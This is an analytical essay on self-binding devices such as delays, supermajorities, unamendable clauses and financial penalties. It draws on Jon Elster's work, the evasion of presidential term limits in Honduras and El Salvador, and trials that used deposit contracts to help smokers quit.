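# Delays, Supermajorities and Cooling-Off Periods as Safeguards against Rash Decisions

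## Elster's account of why and how people bind themselves

Self-binding, or precommitment, means restricting what one can or will do later because one expects to choose badly then. A drinker who hands over the car keys before a party binds himself. Many writers have said that a country does the same when its constitution puts some matters beyond the reach of an ordinary parliamentary vote. Some of these rules require a supermajority, meaning a share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds. Others set a waiting period, which must pass before a decision can take effect, or a cancellation right, which lets people undo a decision for a while afterwards. Both are commonly called "cooling-off periods". Such devices are used in legislatures, gun laws, treaties and stock exchanges, and some companies that build artificial intelligence have promised to pause their work under stated conditions.

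The best-known account of these arrangements comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who has worked on them since his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and later changed his mind about an important part of his account. The title refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, stops their ears with wax and tells them to ignore any plea to untie him. The philosopher Spinoza had already applied the story to politics in the seventeenth century. In a passage Elster places at the head of his chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza compares Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to disobey them if they ever command something unlawful, and adds that Ulysses thanked the crew afterwards.

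Ulysses's thanks matter because he gave two contradictory orders. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares its title with Elster's chapter, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates are supposed to know which Ulysses to trust. For a single person there is a decent answer. Ulysses gave the first order calmly, with the goddess Circe's warning fresh in his mind, disagreed with it only during the song, and stood by it afterwards. Elster came to doubt that a parliament or a nation has any such calm self.

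### What goes wrong between the plan and the act

In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of his paper on precommitment and constitutions, Elster considers a person who, at time 1, wants to do A at time 2 but predicts that he will do B unless something prevents it. Self-binding is whatever he does at time 1 to block B. Elster's main explanations for why someone would expect to depart from his own plan are passion and time-inconsistency.

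Elster uses "passion" broadly, for anger, fear and greed but also for drunkenness and drug cravings. Passion can distort belief, as when someone who meant to leave the car and take a taxi gets drunk and becomes convinced that he is fit to drive. It can crowd out every other thought, as when a person who had resolved to stay calm at an unpleasant meeting explodes at the first provocation. It can also overcome a person who is fully aware of what is happening, such as a smoker trying to quit who accepts a cigarette knowing that he shouldn't. The choice of remedy depends partly on these differences. The drunk driver and the smoker still respond to consequences that are large enough, so a penalty arranged in advance may restrain them. It won't restrain a person in a blind rage, because he isn't weighing consequences at all.

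Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) also lists preference change as a reason people bind themselves. This is a lasting shift in what a person wants that his earlier self would deplore. Some people, for example, refuse a first cigarette for fear of getting hooked. Elster leaves this motive out when he turns to constitutions, where he sees no analogue.

Time-inconsistency can arise without passion. One version comes from the way people discount the future. Standard economics assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward's value is multiplied by a constant factor r for each day of waiting, so a reward of size V due in t days is worth V × r^t today. Behavioural psychologists have argued for a hyperbolic curve instead, in which the same reward is worth V/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant that measures impatience. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens,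 which gives immediate rewards extra weight.

Take k = 1 per day, and let a person choose between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13.

| Seen from | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Day 7 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Day 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Day 9 | 25 | 20 |
| Day 10 | 50 | 25 |

The person prefers the larger reward until day 8 and the smaller one after that, although only time has passed. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because the ratio between the two values stays the same.

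Now suppose the person must place an order by day 7 and cannot change it later. On day 7 he still prefers the larger reward, so he orders it, and when his preference later reverses he cannot act on it. The deadline amounts to three days' notice for the smaller reward. One day's notice would be too short, since by day 9 he already prefers the smaller reward. Three days would be enough whatever the value of k, because a more impatient person switches earlier, but always less than three days before the smaller reward is due. Whoever sets this deadline therefore needs to know the sizes and dates of the rewards, but not how impatient the person is.

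George Ainslie, a psychiatrist and a leading advocate of the hyperbolic account, uses this curve to explain why people resolve to stop drinking or gambling and then fail. Elster thinks that may be right but finds the evidence indecisive, because a craving would produce the same failure. He prefers examples that don't involve craving, such as people who never manage to save for Christmas or get up early. Delaney and Lades (2015) tested 142 people and found no association between present bias, measured with a task that paid real rewards, and self-control problems, measured both as a general trait and in the events of a day the participants reconstructed. A sample this small can't rule out a weak link, but the result does count against treating every rash act as a case of steep discounting.

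The other version of time-inconsistency comes from dealing with people who can see one's incentives. Suppose a government announces zero inflation, and unions and employers believe it and agree on modest wages. The government will then be tempted to expand the money supply, which lowers real wages and raises employment. The unions foresee this and demand higher wages at the outset, so the result is inflation with no extra jobs. The government would have done better if it could have bound itself in advance, even though it wanted only the public good and no one acted in anger.

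### Ways of tying the hands

Elster describes three kinds of device for guarding against these dangers: making an act impossible, making it more burdensome and making it slower. *Ulysses Revisited* adds a fourth, keeping oneself unaware that the option exists, which plays little part in what follows.

Elster takes his example of adding a penalty from the economist Thomas Schelling. A clinic in Denver let cocaine addicts write a letter incriminating themselves, leave it with the clinic and submit to random tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter. One doctor addressed his to the state board of medical examiners, confessing that he had broken the law and asking the board to revoke his licence. The method suits someone who still has enough self-control to be deterred by consequences.

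Elster describes a single mother on a low wage whose boyfriend invites her to a crack party on payday. She gives a neighbour the money she needs for that week's rent and food, and tells the neighbour not to return it before Monday, however hard she begs. Elster counts this as making it impossible to spend the money, and it does put the money out of reach while the drug has its effect. But it works only as long as the neighbour refuses to give the money back, just as the ropes held Ulysses only as long as his rowers refused to untie him.

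Slower devices are common in saving. Members of the old Christmas clubs brought a deposit in person each week, could not withdraw it until late November and earned little or no interest. They wanted such an account, despite its poor terms, because they couldn't get at the money. Elster makes the same point about closing liquor shops on Saturdays, so that anyone who wants to drink on Saturday has to buy on Friday. The measure reduces consumption among heavy drinkers.

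Delay differs from the other two devices in its aim. People make an act impossible or ruinously expensive to prevent it, but they delay an act only to avoid doing it on impulse. A saver who accepts a delay on withdrawals, for example, may still have excellent reasons to take the money out early. This makes delay the mildest of the devices, but it also limits what delay can do. Elster notes that delay doesn't solve the problem of credibility, because unions that expect the government to inflate will hardly relax on learning that it must wait a month first.

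### Why delay suits passion, and why people seldom choose it

Delay is an appealing safeguard against decisions made in anger or fear, because these states pass. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, says that because emotions tend to have a "short half-life", any obstacle to immediate action could be an effective remedy.

A simple calculation, which Elster does not make himself, gives the length of delay needed for a passion to cool. Suppose a passion starts at intensity P, loses half its strength every h hours, and lets the person judge soundly once it has fallen to R. The wait must then last h × log₂(P/R) hours. If h is 2 and the passion starts at eight times the safe level, the wait is 6 hours. Doubling the initial intensity adds only 2 hours, while doubling the half-life adds 6. The length of a useful waiting period therefore depends far more on how slowly the passion fades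 than on how intense it is at the start. A waiting period can be practical for a momentary passion, which fades within hours or weeks. For a standing passion such as ethnic hatred, which lasts for years, the wait would be longer than any legislature would accept.

This formula is too unreliable for setting a real waiting period. Elster (2015), in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, concedes that little if anything is known about how fast emotions decay, or even about the shape of the decay curve. The formula also assumes that nothing provokes the person again in the meantime.

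Elster remarks that people nevertheless rarely impose delays on themselves to counteract passion, and suggests that the technology for doing so may be lacking. Counting to ten is the only self-imposed delay most people know, and nothing enforces it. Most of the working examples are delays that public authorities impose on other people.

Part of the explanation is what Elster calls urgency, a preference for acting now over acting later. He distinguishes it from impatience, the preference for getting a reward now over getting it later. An angry person may be willing to wait years for satisfaction but still be unable to bear doing nothing now. Urgency also stops people from gathering information. Someone who marries in haste may regret it because the feeling faded or because he never took the time to find out what the other person was like. Elster points out that a customary long engagement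 guards against both problems.

People in the heat of the moment may refuse a delay for two further reasons, which rest on opposite beliefs. First, people in a "hot" state have trouble imagining themselves calm, so they misjudge how soon the feeling will pass and see no point in waiting. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. Second, Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, describes people who know the feeling will pass and therefore hurry to retaliate while they are still angry enough to enjoy it. He also suspects that urgency is the strain of holding an action back from moment to moment, which would make waiting tiring as well as unwelcome.

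Assemblies have done no better than individuals at binding themselves. On July 28, 1789, the French constituent assembly adopted rules of procedure that required discussion on three different days for any legislative or constitutional proposal. Many deputies knew the British practice of reading a bill several times and wanted the same protection. On the night of August 4, with castles burning in the countryside, the assembly ignored the rule and virtually abolished feudalism in one sitting. When a deputy complained two days later, others answered that "an élan of patriotism does not need three days". Norway's constituent assembly also broke its own rule in 1814. Its rules of April 12 barred discussion of any subject not announced the day before, but on April 16 it took up a proposal and adopted it the same day over the objections of several speakers. As Elster puts it, the emotions swept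 away the rules meant to contain them. In both cases, the only people who could enforce the rule were those it restrained, so they were able to set it aside.

### From one person to a constitution

When Elster moves from individuals to constitutions, raising the cost of a decision almost drops out of his list of devices. He allows one partial exception, from Norway, where the government may give the central bank instructions but must inform parliament when it does, so meddling hurts it politically. Elster does not explain this change at length, but his paper contains a likely reason. An individual can leave a letter with a clinic, but a society has nothing outside itself to hold the letter, apart from international bodies with powers of enforcement such as the International Monetary Fund.

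Elster discusses two devices, supermajorities and the separation of powers. A supermajority rule makes a decision harder by requiring more votes for it, and Elster treats the unamendable clause, which no lawful vote can change, as its limiting case. The separation of powers takes a decision away from the body most likely to misuse it. His chief illustration is an independent central bank, because a government that cannot set the money supply can no longer be suspected of planning to inflate. China in the 1980s lacked such a separation. The leadership freed agriculture and may well have wanted to promise farmers that it would leave them alone, but it held all the power and had no way to make itself unable to interfere. Farmers had to reckon with a reversal, and often spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them in the land.

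A constitutional restraint also needs something to protect it. Polish law once required a two-thirds majority in parliament to overturn a ruling of the constitutional court. But parliament could amend that law by simple majority, so the two-thirds requirement had no real force. Elster says that such restraints work only because other restraints surround them. The same problem arises wherever an organisation can freely rewrite the document that sets its limits.

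Elster gives delays and supermajority requirements different purposes, though both make laws harder to pass. Delays guard against momentary passions. Most deputies in the French assembly of 1789 saw the king's suspensive veto, which could hold up a law for a fixed time but not kill it, as a brake on an inflamed majority. Elster attributes their choice of a merely suspensive veto partly to their own fear of what the Paris crowds might do to anyone who voted for a stronger one. The American framers, who gave their president a veto that Congress can override only with two thirds of the votes, feared laws printing paper money or cancelling debts. Supporters of such laws had a lasting interest in them and would want them just as much a year later. Delay would not weaken that motive, but a higher threshold can block such laws if the people who share the interest fall short of it.

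A supermajority could in principle also restrain standing passions, such as religious or ethnic hatred, but Elster thinks it would be hard to get anyone to adopt one for that purpose. Bulgaria would have benefited from strong constitutional protection for its Turkish minority, but the majority in its constituent assembly shared the general hostility to Turks. The 1991 constitution gave minorities the weakest protection of any new constitution in Eastern Europe, and even that owed much to pressure from the Council of Europe. Framers may guard against a sudden passion because they can imagine regretting it, but they don't want to guard against a hatred that they feel all the time and regard as good sense. Elster adds that minorities deserve unamendable rights in any case. He thinks the better arguments for supermajorities concern stability, including a mathematical result that a 64% rule can,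 under fairly weak conditions, prevent voting cycles.

If the two devices do different jobs, it seems odd that several countries' constitutions allow a larger majority to act after a shorter delay. In Bulgaria, an amendment passes if three quarters of all members support it in three votes on three different days. If it wins between two thirds and three quarters, its supporters may bring it back after two to five months and pass it with two thirds. On Elster's account, this practice is questionable because the vote count alone cannot show whether a near-unanimous chamber has found a measure that everyone can accept or is in the grip of the sort of enthusiasm that swept Paris on August 4. In the second case, it needs the delay more than a divided chamber does.

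### Seip's objection

In 1979 Elster suggested that periodic elections could be read as a way for the electorate to bind itself against its own impulsiveness. He now calls this a plain mistake, since no electorate ever bound itself in this way. The fact that voters cannot recall their representatives at will probably has more to do with politicians' motives than with voters' motives.

A remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, his friend and mentor, changed Elster's mind. Elster (2000) quotes it in *Preface and Acknowledgments*: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." He finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He observes that even Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in the rowers' ears.

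In the French constitution of 1791, the assembly bound the king rather than itself, although the result looks like a state limiting itself. One clause forbade him to station troops within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature without its consent. The assembly remembered that Louis XVI had massed soldiers around it two years earlier, and it gave him no say in the clause. Even a constitution written in the name of "we the people" may not be a case of a group binding itself. Suppose 51% of a constituent assembly favours strong property rights and expects to lose its majority soon. It can use its current majority to write a rule that only 67% can undo, which restricts its future opponents but doesn't stop it from doing what it already wanted to do.

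Elster does find some real cases of political self-binding, starting with Hungary, where the parliament of 1989–1990 created a constitutional court strong enough to strike down parliament's own laws. But in the 2015 paper, Elster says that Communist leaders insisted on the court in the negotiations of 1989 as insurance. They expected that if they lost the first free elections, the new parliament would pass harsh laws against them and the court would strike those laws down. Both predictions came true. Elster's leading example fits Seip's description so well that Seip was probably closer to the truth than Elster allows when he calls that description "too stark".

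Elster sees a difference between persons and societies behind the historical cases. In his view, a person torn between a plan and an impulse still has a governing part that can plan for the long term and restrain the rest. No group in a society has an inherent right to play that part. Educated elites once assumed the role and saw themselves as restraining the passions of the multitude. Today, he says, claims to speak for everyone's long-term interest are usually opportunistic and hypocritical. He concludes that restraining passion is the most important motive when individuals bind themselves but the least important for constitutional constraints, where stability matters most, followed by overcoming time-inconsistency.

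That ranking concerns constitutions. It applies less when a state makes a gun buyer or a divorcing couple wait, because there an individual feels the passion and the authority imposing the delay does not share it at the time. Such rules fit Seip's description, since legislators are binding others. They may serve their purpose better for that reason, as the fate of the three-day rule in Paris suggests.

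### How to tell whether a device worked

Elster separates the question of why someone introduced a restraint from the question of what it does. A faction may write a rule to hamper its rivals and still protect everyone from a rash decision, while a rule written with good intentions may do nothing. Knowing why someone introduced a rule therefore does not show whether it worked.

A self-binding rule has to hold even when somebody badly wants to get round it. The French three-day rule lasted one week. If nobody has yet had a reason to break a rule, its record of compliance doesn't show whether it is strong. Much depends on who can suspend the rule, and on whether that is the same person or body it restrains.

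A waiting period can hold and still achieve nothing but delay, if every buyer comes back afterwards and does exactly what he had planned. A rule can also be wrongly credited with calming people down, since a passion may fade without it before anyone acts. Only a comparison with similar people, places or years without the device can show whether it changed the outcome, and good comparisons are scarce for constitutions, which are few and differ in many ways.

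Self-binding can also block or delay good decisions along with bad ones, and a rigid rule may leave no way out in an emergency. Elster adds a drawback that defenders of delay tend to overlook, which is that reforms that hurt well-organised interests may need passion to pass at all. Before 1789 nearly everyone could see that the old division of France into provinces was a mess, but privileged groups had blocked every attempt to change it. When the assembly redrew the map that autumn, the deputy Clermont-Tonnerre told his colleagues that uniform measures could not be taken in calm times. A cooling-off period long enough to stop a panic might also have stopped this reform.

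## Removing options: presidential term limits in Honduras and El Salvador

Most constitutional rules can be amended with enough votes, but an unamendable clause is supposed to hold however large the majority. It usually lists the provisions that cannot be amended. If a legislature votes to amend one anyway, someone, normally a court, has to treat the vote as void. This is where a constitution comes closest to binding itself completely, because the clause removes the option of changing the rules instead of making it slow or difficult.

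No one outside the society enforces its constitution. Elster concludes that even an unamendable clause is not strictly binding, since people can always act outside the constitution. Charles de Gaulle did something close to this in France when he wanted voters to elect the president directly. He ignored the constitution's amendment procedures and called a referendum under an article that most jurists thought did not apply to amendments.

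Elster also notices a gap in the German and Romanian constitutions. Each lists provisions that nobody may amend, but neither list includes the article that contains it. Read literally, the constitutions would let a legislature delete the list and then change whatever it had protected.

Presidential term limits are a natural use for an unamendable clause. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins 2011) describes these limits as precommitments by which a country restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader. A leader can stay popular for years, so a short delay would offer little protection. Honduras and El Salvador both banned immediate re-election and made the ban unamendable, but neither ban survived.

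### Honduras: the court removes the ban

*Honduras* (Landau 2015) describes three parts of the ban on presidential re-election in the country's 1982 constitution. Article 239 limited presidents to one four-year term in their lifetime, and article 374 made that rule unamendable by any procedure. Article 239 also included a penalty, later called the poison pill, under which an official who tried to change the ban would lose office and be ineligible for ten years. Elster found almost no constitutional provisions that deter a decision by attaching bad consequences to it, but this penalty is a clear example.

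Manuel Zelaya became president of Honduras in 2006 and soon began to suggest that an elected assembly should write a new constitution. His opponents said that he wanted to get rid of the term limit, which he never admitted. Courts ruled that a public consultation on the idea would be illegal, but Zelaya pressed on with a "non-binding" vote. Early on June 28, 2009, senior officers came to his residence and made him board a plane to Costa Rica. Although the constitution gave it no power to remove a president, Congress met later that day, declared that Zelaya had forfeited his office by violating article 239, and replaced him with the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti.

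The ban arguably held in 2009, because Zelaya left office without changing it, but nobody knows whether he would have sought another term. Marsteintredet, a scholar of Latin American term limits, describes the ban as a legal pretext that Zelaya's opponents used to oust him. Landau, who helped analyse the crisis for the country's truth commission, reports that both sides broke the constitution. The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended Honduras for two years, and the country lost much of its foreign aid.

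The events that ended the ban began with a dispute about the police. In late 2012, four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber voted to strike down a law that gave the police chief sweeping powers to dismiss officers. At the governing National Party's initiative, Congress removed and replaced all four judges. Congress again had no power to do this when it acted, and gave itself the power afterwards.

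On April 22, 2015, the new chamber ruled on a complaint from a former president and fifteen National Party legislators. It set aside the one-term limit, the clause that made the limit unamendable, and the penalty for trying to change it. Courts in several countries have held that a constitutional amendment can be unconstitutional if it undermines the constitution's basic structure. Colombia's court had used this doctrine in 2010 to stop President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. The Honduran judges applied a version of it to the original 1982 text rather than to an amendment. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) ask in the title of a later article whether the doctrine has produced an "unconstitutional constitution".

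The judges also held that the ban violated freedom of speech and the voters' right to choose. The speech argument has some force against a rule that punished officials for proposing a change. But as Landau and Brian Sheppard argue in I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, a defect in that penalty is no reason to strike down the ban itself. Many of the politicians who had thought article 239 important enough to justify removing a president in 2009 now wanted to remove it. By November 2017, ConstitutionNet was reporting that President Juan Orlando Hernández was seeking a second term, although nobody had amended the unamendable clause.

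### El Salvador: four steps in four years

An unamendable ban on re-election had already failed once in El Salvador. The constitution of 1886 banned consecutive re-election and made the ban unamendable. As Olmedo (2025) recounts in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez got around it in 1939 with an entirely new constitution, which kept the ban but let the legislature extend his mandate "on this one occasion only". He amended that constitution in 1944 to allow himself another term, and his regime collapsed the same year.

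The drafters of the 1983 constitution tried much harder. They wrote six provisions on the subject:

- Nobody who had held the presidency in the immediately preceding term could stand.
- No president could stay in office "even for one more day" after a five-year term.
- The Legislative Assembly had to refuse to recognise a president who did.
- Citizens who promoted re-election lost their citizenship rights.
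- A violation of the rule that the presidency must change hands "compels insurrection".
- Article 248 barred any amendment of the clauses on that rule.

The line about insurrection is a strange thing to find in a constitution, but it at least shows that the drafters were counting on the population to enforce the term limit.

Article 248 of El Salvador's constitution also slowed down every other amendment. One legislature had to adopt an amendment by half its members plus one, and the next had to ratify it by two thirds. Norway and Sweden have similar rules that have lasted. El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber reinforced these limits. It ruled in 2014 that a former president must wait two full terms before running again, and in 2020 that no one could amend this waiting period.

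On May 1, 2021, El Salvador's Assembly removed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed new ones the same day, without following the selection procedure in the constitution. On September 3, the new judges ruled that consecutive re-election was allowed. They said the ban on anyone who had held the office in the preceding term applied to the previous president, not the sitting one. This reading allowed President Nayib Bukele, elected in 2019, to run for a second term but not a third. He began his second term on June 1, 2024.

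Next, on April 29, 2024, the outgoing Assembly voted to add to article 248 a way of amending the constitution without the approval of two legislatures. A decree of the Asamblea Legislativa (2026) gives the current rule: after the first vote, either the next Assembly ratifies an amendment by two thirds, or the same Assembly does so by three quarters. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress Amended Constitution Article 248 for Enhanced Legislative Efficiency* (2024) quotes a sponsor, Ana Figueroa, who said that the change took nothing away and was "adding one more lock". This is wrong, because the old route stayed open, and an extra way of passing an amendment cannot make amendments harder to pass, even if its threshold is higher.

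The change itself had to pass two legislatures, but the timing removed most of the value of that requirement. The usual argument for it is that voters can respond at an election between the two votes. By April 2024 they had already chosen the next Assembly. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that tracks democratic institutions, pointed out at the time that Bukele's party, New Ideas, was about to hold 54 of its 60 seats. The sponsors therefore knew who would ratify their proposal before they made it. The new Assembly ratified it on January 29, 2025, by 57 votes to three. According to EFE's *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution* (2025), the governing party said it needed the tools to respond to a fast-changing world.

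Three quarters of the 60 seats is 45, so New Ideas could now amend the constitution alone with nine votes to spare. The opposition had only three of the sixteen seats it needed to block an amendment.

On July 31, 2025, the Assembly adopted and ratified the end of presidential term limits in a single evening, again by 57 to three. It also lengthened the term to six years, abolished the run-off, and shortened Bukele's current term to bring the next presidential election to 2027. The law still required the official gazette to publish an amendment between the two votes. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) describes how the party's leader in the Assembly, Christian Guevara, met this requirement by holding up certificates of publication. The newest issue on the gazette's website was a week old, and the site was still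 out of date at noon the next day.

The constitution still contained the clause that made the ban unamendable. When the Assembly rewrote the ratification rule in article 248, it did not change the list of protected provisions, so it never needed the loophole that Elster noticed. Olmedo argues that the July vote therefore broke a limit that the same party had chosen to keep. He is right about the text, but only the court, whose judges the Assembly had replaced in 2021, could have voided the vote.

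The order of events matters. If the court had survived, it could have blocked Bukele's second term and later enforced the unamendable clause. If the two-legislature rule alone had survived, the July 2025 amendments would have had to wait for the Assembly due to be elected in 2027. That might not have saved the term limit, given Bukele's popularity. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him, though 57.9% also thought that criticising him or the government could bring them trouble. The delay would at least have given opponents two years to organise, and voters a chance to elect the 21 dissenting legislators needed to deny the amendments a two-thirds majority in the next Assembly.

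### How often presidents overstay

Two failures in neighbouring countries do not show that term limits are useless. The best count is in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020). They examined every country with a presidential term limit since 2000, except some very small and unusual ones, and found 234 cases in 106 countries in which an incumbent's last permitted term was due to expire. They used news reports and earlier research to establish what each president did. Attempts to stay included formal steps, such as introducing an amendment, and serious informal efforts that caused unrest, but not jokes or passing remarks.

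They found sixty attempts, of which forty succeeded.

| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues say that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. (The 60 attempts equal only about a quarter of the 234 presidents, presumably because some presidents lost office before their term ended.) If a third tried and two thirds of those succeeded, roughly one president in five overstayed. That is a much better record than the Central American cases suggest. Term limits can't account for all of it, since some of those who left would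 have retired or lost anyway, and the study has no comparison group of countries without limits. The data end in August 2018, so they don't cover El Salvador's experience.

None of the sixty attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution, although earlier research found nine such cases between 1870 and 1993. Modern presidents want legal cover, which helps explain why New Ideas took such care over gazette certificates.

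Courts stopped only one of the attempts to evade term limits, in Colombia in 2010. Niger's constitutional court tried to stop another and failed. Courts played some part in 30% of the successful attempts, usually by approving them. The high success rate of the judicial route is a little misleading, because presidents presumably choose it when they already control the judges. But unamendable clauses are weak for the same reason. They rely entirely on courts for enforcement, and a party strong enough to want such a clause gone can often replace the judges.

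Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba dropped an amendment the day before its introduction, when he realised it might lose. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that an amendment is easier to resist than a court ruling because it is highly visible and gives opponents something to organise around. If so, requiring a long, public amendment process may protect a term limit better than forbidding amendment, which leaves presidents to seek a way round the limit in court.

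These cases also give some support to Elster's exception for outside institutions. Only one attempt through the courts failed, and it failed because a regional court intervened. Outside pressure on El Salvador has been much weaker. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that indefinite re-election is incompatible with representative democracy, but the opinion was not binding. After the July 2025 vote, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights expressed concern.

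### The danger of a rule that nobody can change

The governing party's talk of a fast-changing world was self-serving, but the worry that unchangeable rules can do harm is an old one. In the passage that opens *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza writes approvingly of the Persians, whose kings could not repeal their own laws, and cites chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. But that chapter shows the danger of such a restriction. King Darius signs a decree that his officials designed to trap Daniel, spends the day looking for a way to save him, and then has to send him to the lions.

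The American framers had a more practical argument about this on August 16, 1787, which Madison recorded in *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. The draft constitution let Congress "emit bills on the credit of the United States", meaning paper money, and Gouverneur Morris moved to delete the words. George Mason had "a mortal hatred to paper money" but would not tie the legislature's hands, because he could not foresee every emergency. He said the recent war could not have been fought under such a ban. (Elster's Spanish text attributes this remark to a "George Madison".) Oliver Ellsworth disagreed, and thought it a good moment to "shut and bar the door" while the damage paper money had done was fresh in people's minds.

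The delegates voted nine states to two to delete the words that explicitly permitted Congress to issue notes, but they did not add a prohibition, which left Congress some room to act. Madison went along with this because he believed the government could still issue notes when it was safe and proper.

Madison was more willing to restrict the states. In the debate printed in *Article 1, Section 10, Clause 1* (University of Chicago Press), he accepted that a flat ban on state interference with private contracts would cause inconvenience, but supported it because he thought its usefulness would outweigh that. He also predicted that legislatures would find ways to evade it. Mason again objected that unforeseen cases would arise. Both men's worries apply to Honduras. A single four-year term may be too short, and South Koreans have long debated whether their own single five-year term is. But Hondurans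 had no lawful way to try even a modest change, such as allowing one re-election, and an official who proposed it could lose his post.

The Honduran judges made some use of this point in 2015, citing the truth commission's view that the clause's unamendable nature may have contributed to the crisis of 2009. Tocqueville, after helping to draft the French constitution of 1848, wrote that it was safer to make orderly change easy, and compared the French to lunatics who might become enraged if bound too tightly. This is a decent argument for a term limit that is difficult but possible to amend, but it doesn't justify a ruling that left Honduras with no limit.

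A common reply to Mason is that a constitution can keep its strict rules and add emergency powers. Elster thinks this may be enough in wartime. He doubts that it covers a sudden economic shock, which may not legally count as an emergency but could still make a rigid monetary rule disastrous for employment. For that case, he suggests leaving the decision to an independent central bank and letting a legislative supermajority dismiss its board if the board proves dangerously inflexible.

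An exception for emergencies works even less well for term limits, because it helps the person the limit restrains, and that person often has a large say in whether an emergency exists. All three presidents who tried to stay in office mainly by delaying an election, citing some form of instability, succeeded. Many constitutions instead forbid amendments during a state of emergency. This guards against changes made in panic or on the pretext of an emergency, but it also rules out the wartime adjustment that Mason had in mind.

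Another way to soften a term limit is to let the president return later. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit if they can hope to return, and that rivals can grow stronger while they are away. El Salvador is a difficult case for this argument. After 2014 its rule also let presidents return, but only after two full terms, or ten years, and Bukele did not wait. A shorter absence might have tempted him more, but it would also have given his rivals less time to grow stronger.

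## Imposing costs: fines for budget deficits in the European Union

A penalty leaves an act possible but makes it more expensive. It restrains someone only when p × F is greater than G, where p is the chance that the penalty will be enforced, F is its size and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, describe a runner called Rachel who, before a ten-mile training session, promises a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. Suppose that once she is tired, walking is worth $100 to her. The promise keeps her running only if she thinks the friend is more than 10% likely to collect. If she puts the chance at 5%, the expected penalty is $50 and she walks. Raising the stake to $3,000 may not help, because a friend who feels awkward about taking $1,000 will feel worse about taking $3,000. The expected penalty would be $150 if the chance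 of collection stayed at 5%, but if it drops to 3%, the penalty is $90 and Rachel still walks.

A penalty can also take someone's money without changing what they do. If Rachel is so exhausted that she walks anyway and the friend collects, she loses $1,000 and gains no training. Bryan and colleagues add that Rachel may be a better judge when she is tired than when she made the promise, because by then she knows how much the run hurts and no longer has to guess. That is a reason to allow exceptions, such as for an injury, but every exception gives her something to argue about when the friend asks for the money.

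### Smokers who staked their own money

The best evidence on penalties of this kind comes from trials with smokers. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. A smoker could open it with 50 pesos, about a dollar, and add as much as he liked. After six months he took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back, and if he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity.

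Of the 2,000 smokers in the trial, 781 received this offer and 83 of them (11%) signed. By the end, they had put in an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. The main test was a surprise test at twelve months, when no money depended on the result any more. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the many people whom the bank could not find or who refused the test.

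This is a large effect for an offer that nine people in ten turned down, and perhaps too large. Even the lowest estimate, 3.4 points, implies about 27 extra quitters among the 781, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the twelve-month test. The deposits can't explain the whole difference, even if every one of those 21 would otherwise have gone on smoking. The remainder may be chance, as the estimate is imprecise, or the offer may have prompted a few people to quit without signing. The deposits also came bundled with something else. Most of those who signed got a weekly visit from a bank employee who collected the money, and Giné and colleagues could not separate the fear of losing the deposit from the embarrassment of smelling of smoke when the collector called. (Karlan was also president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.)

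About two thirds of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. One woman who passed worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She resisted while her savings were at stake but started smoking again soon after the one-year mark.

*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared penalties with rewards directly. The trial enrolled 2,538 employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends, who had all shown an interest in quitting. Some could earn about $800 for giving up smoking. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with another $650 if they quit. A control group got the usual advice and aids. To count as having quit, participants had to pass saliva or urine tests at two weeks, one month and six months.

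| Offer | Accepted it | Quit for six months, among everyone offered | Quit for six months, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 90.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Deposit plus reward | 13.7% | 10.2% | 52.3% |
| Usual care | – | 6.0% | – |

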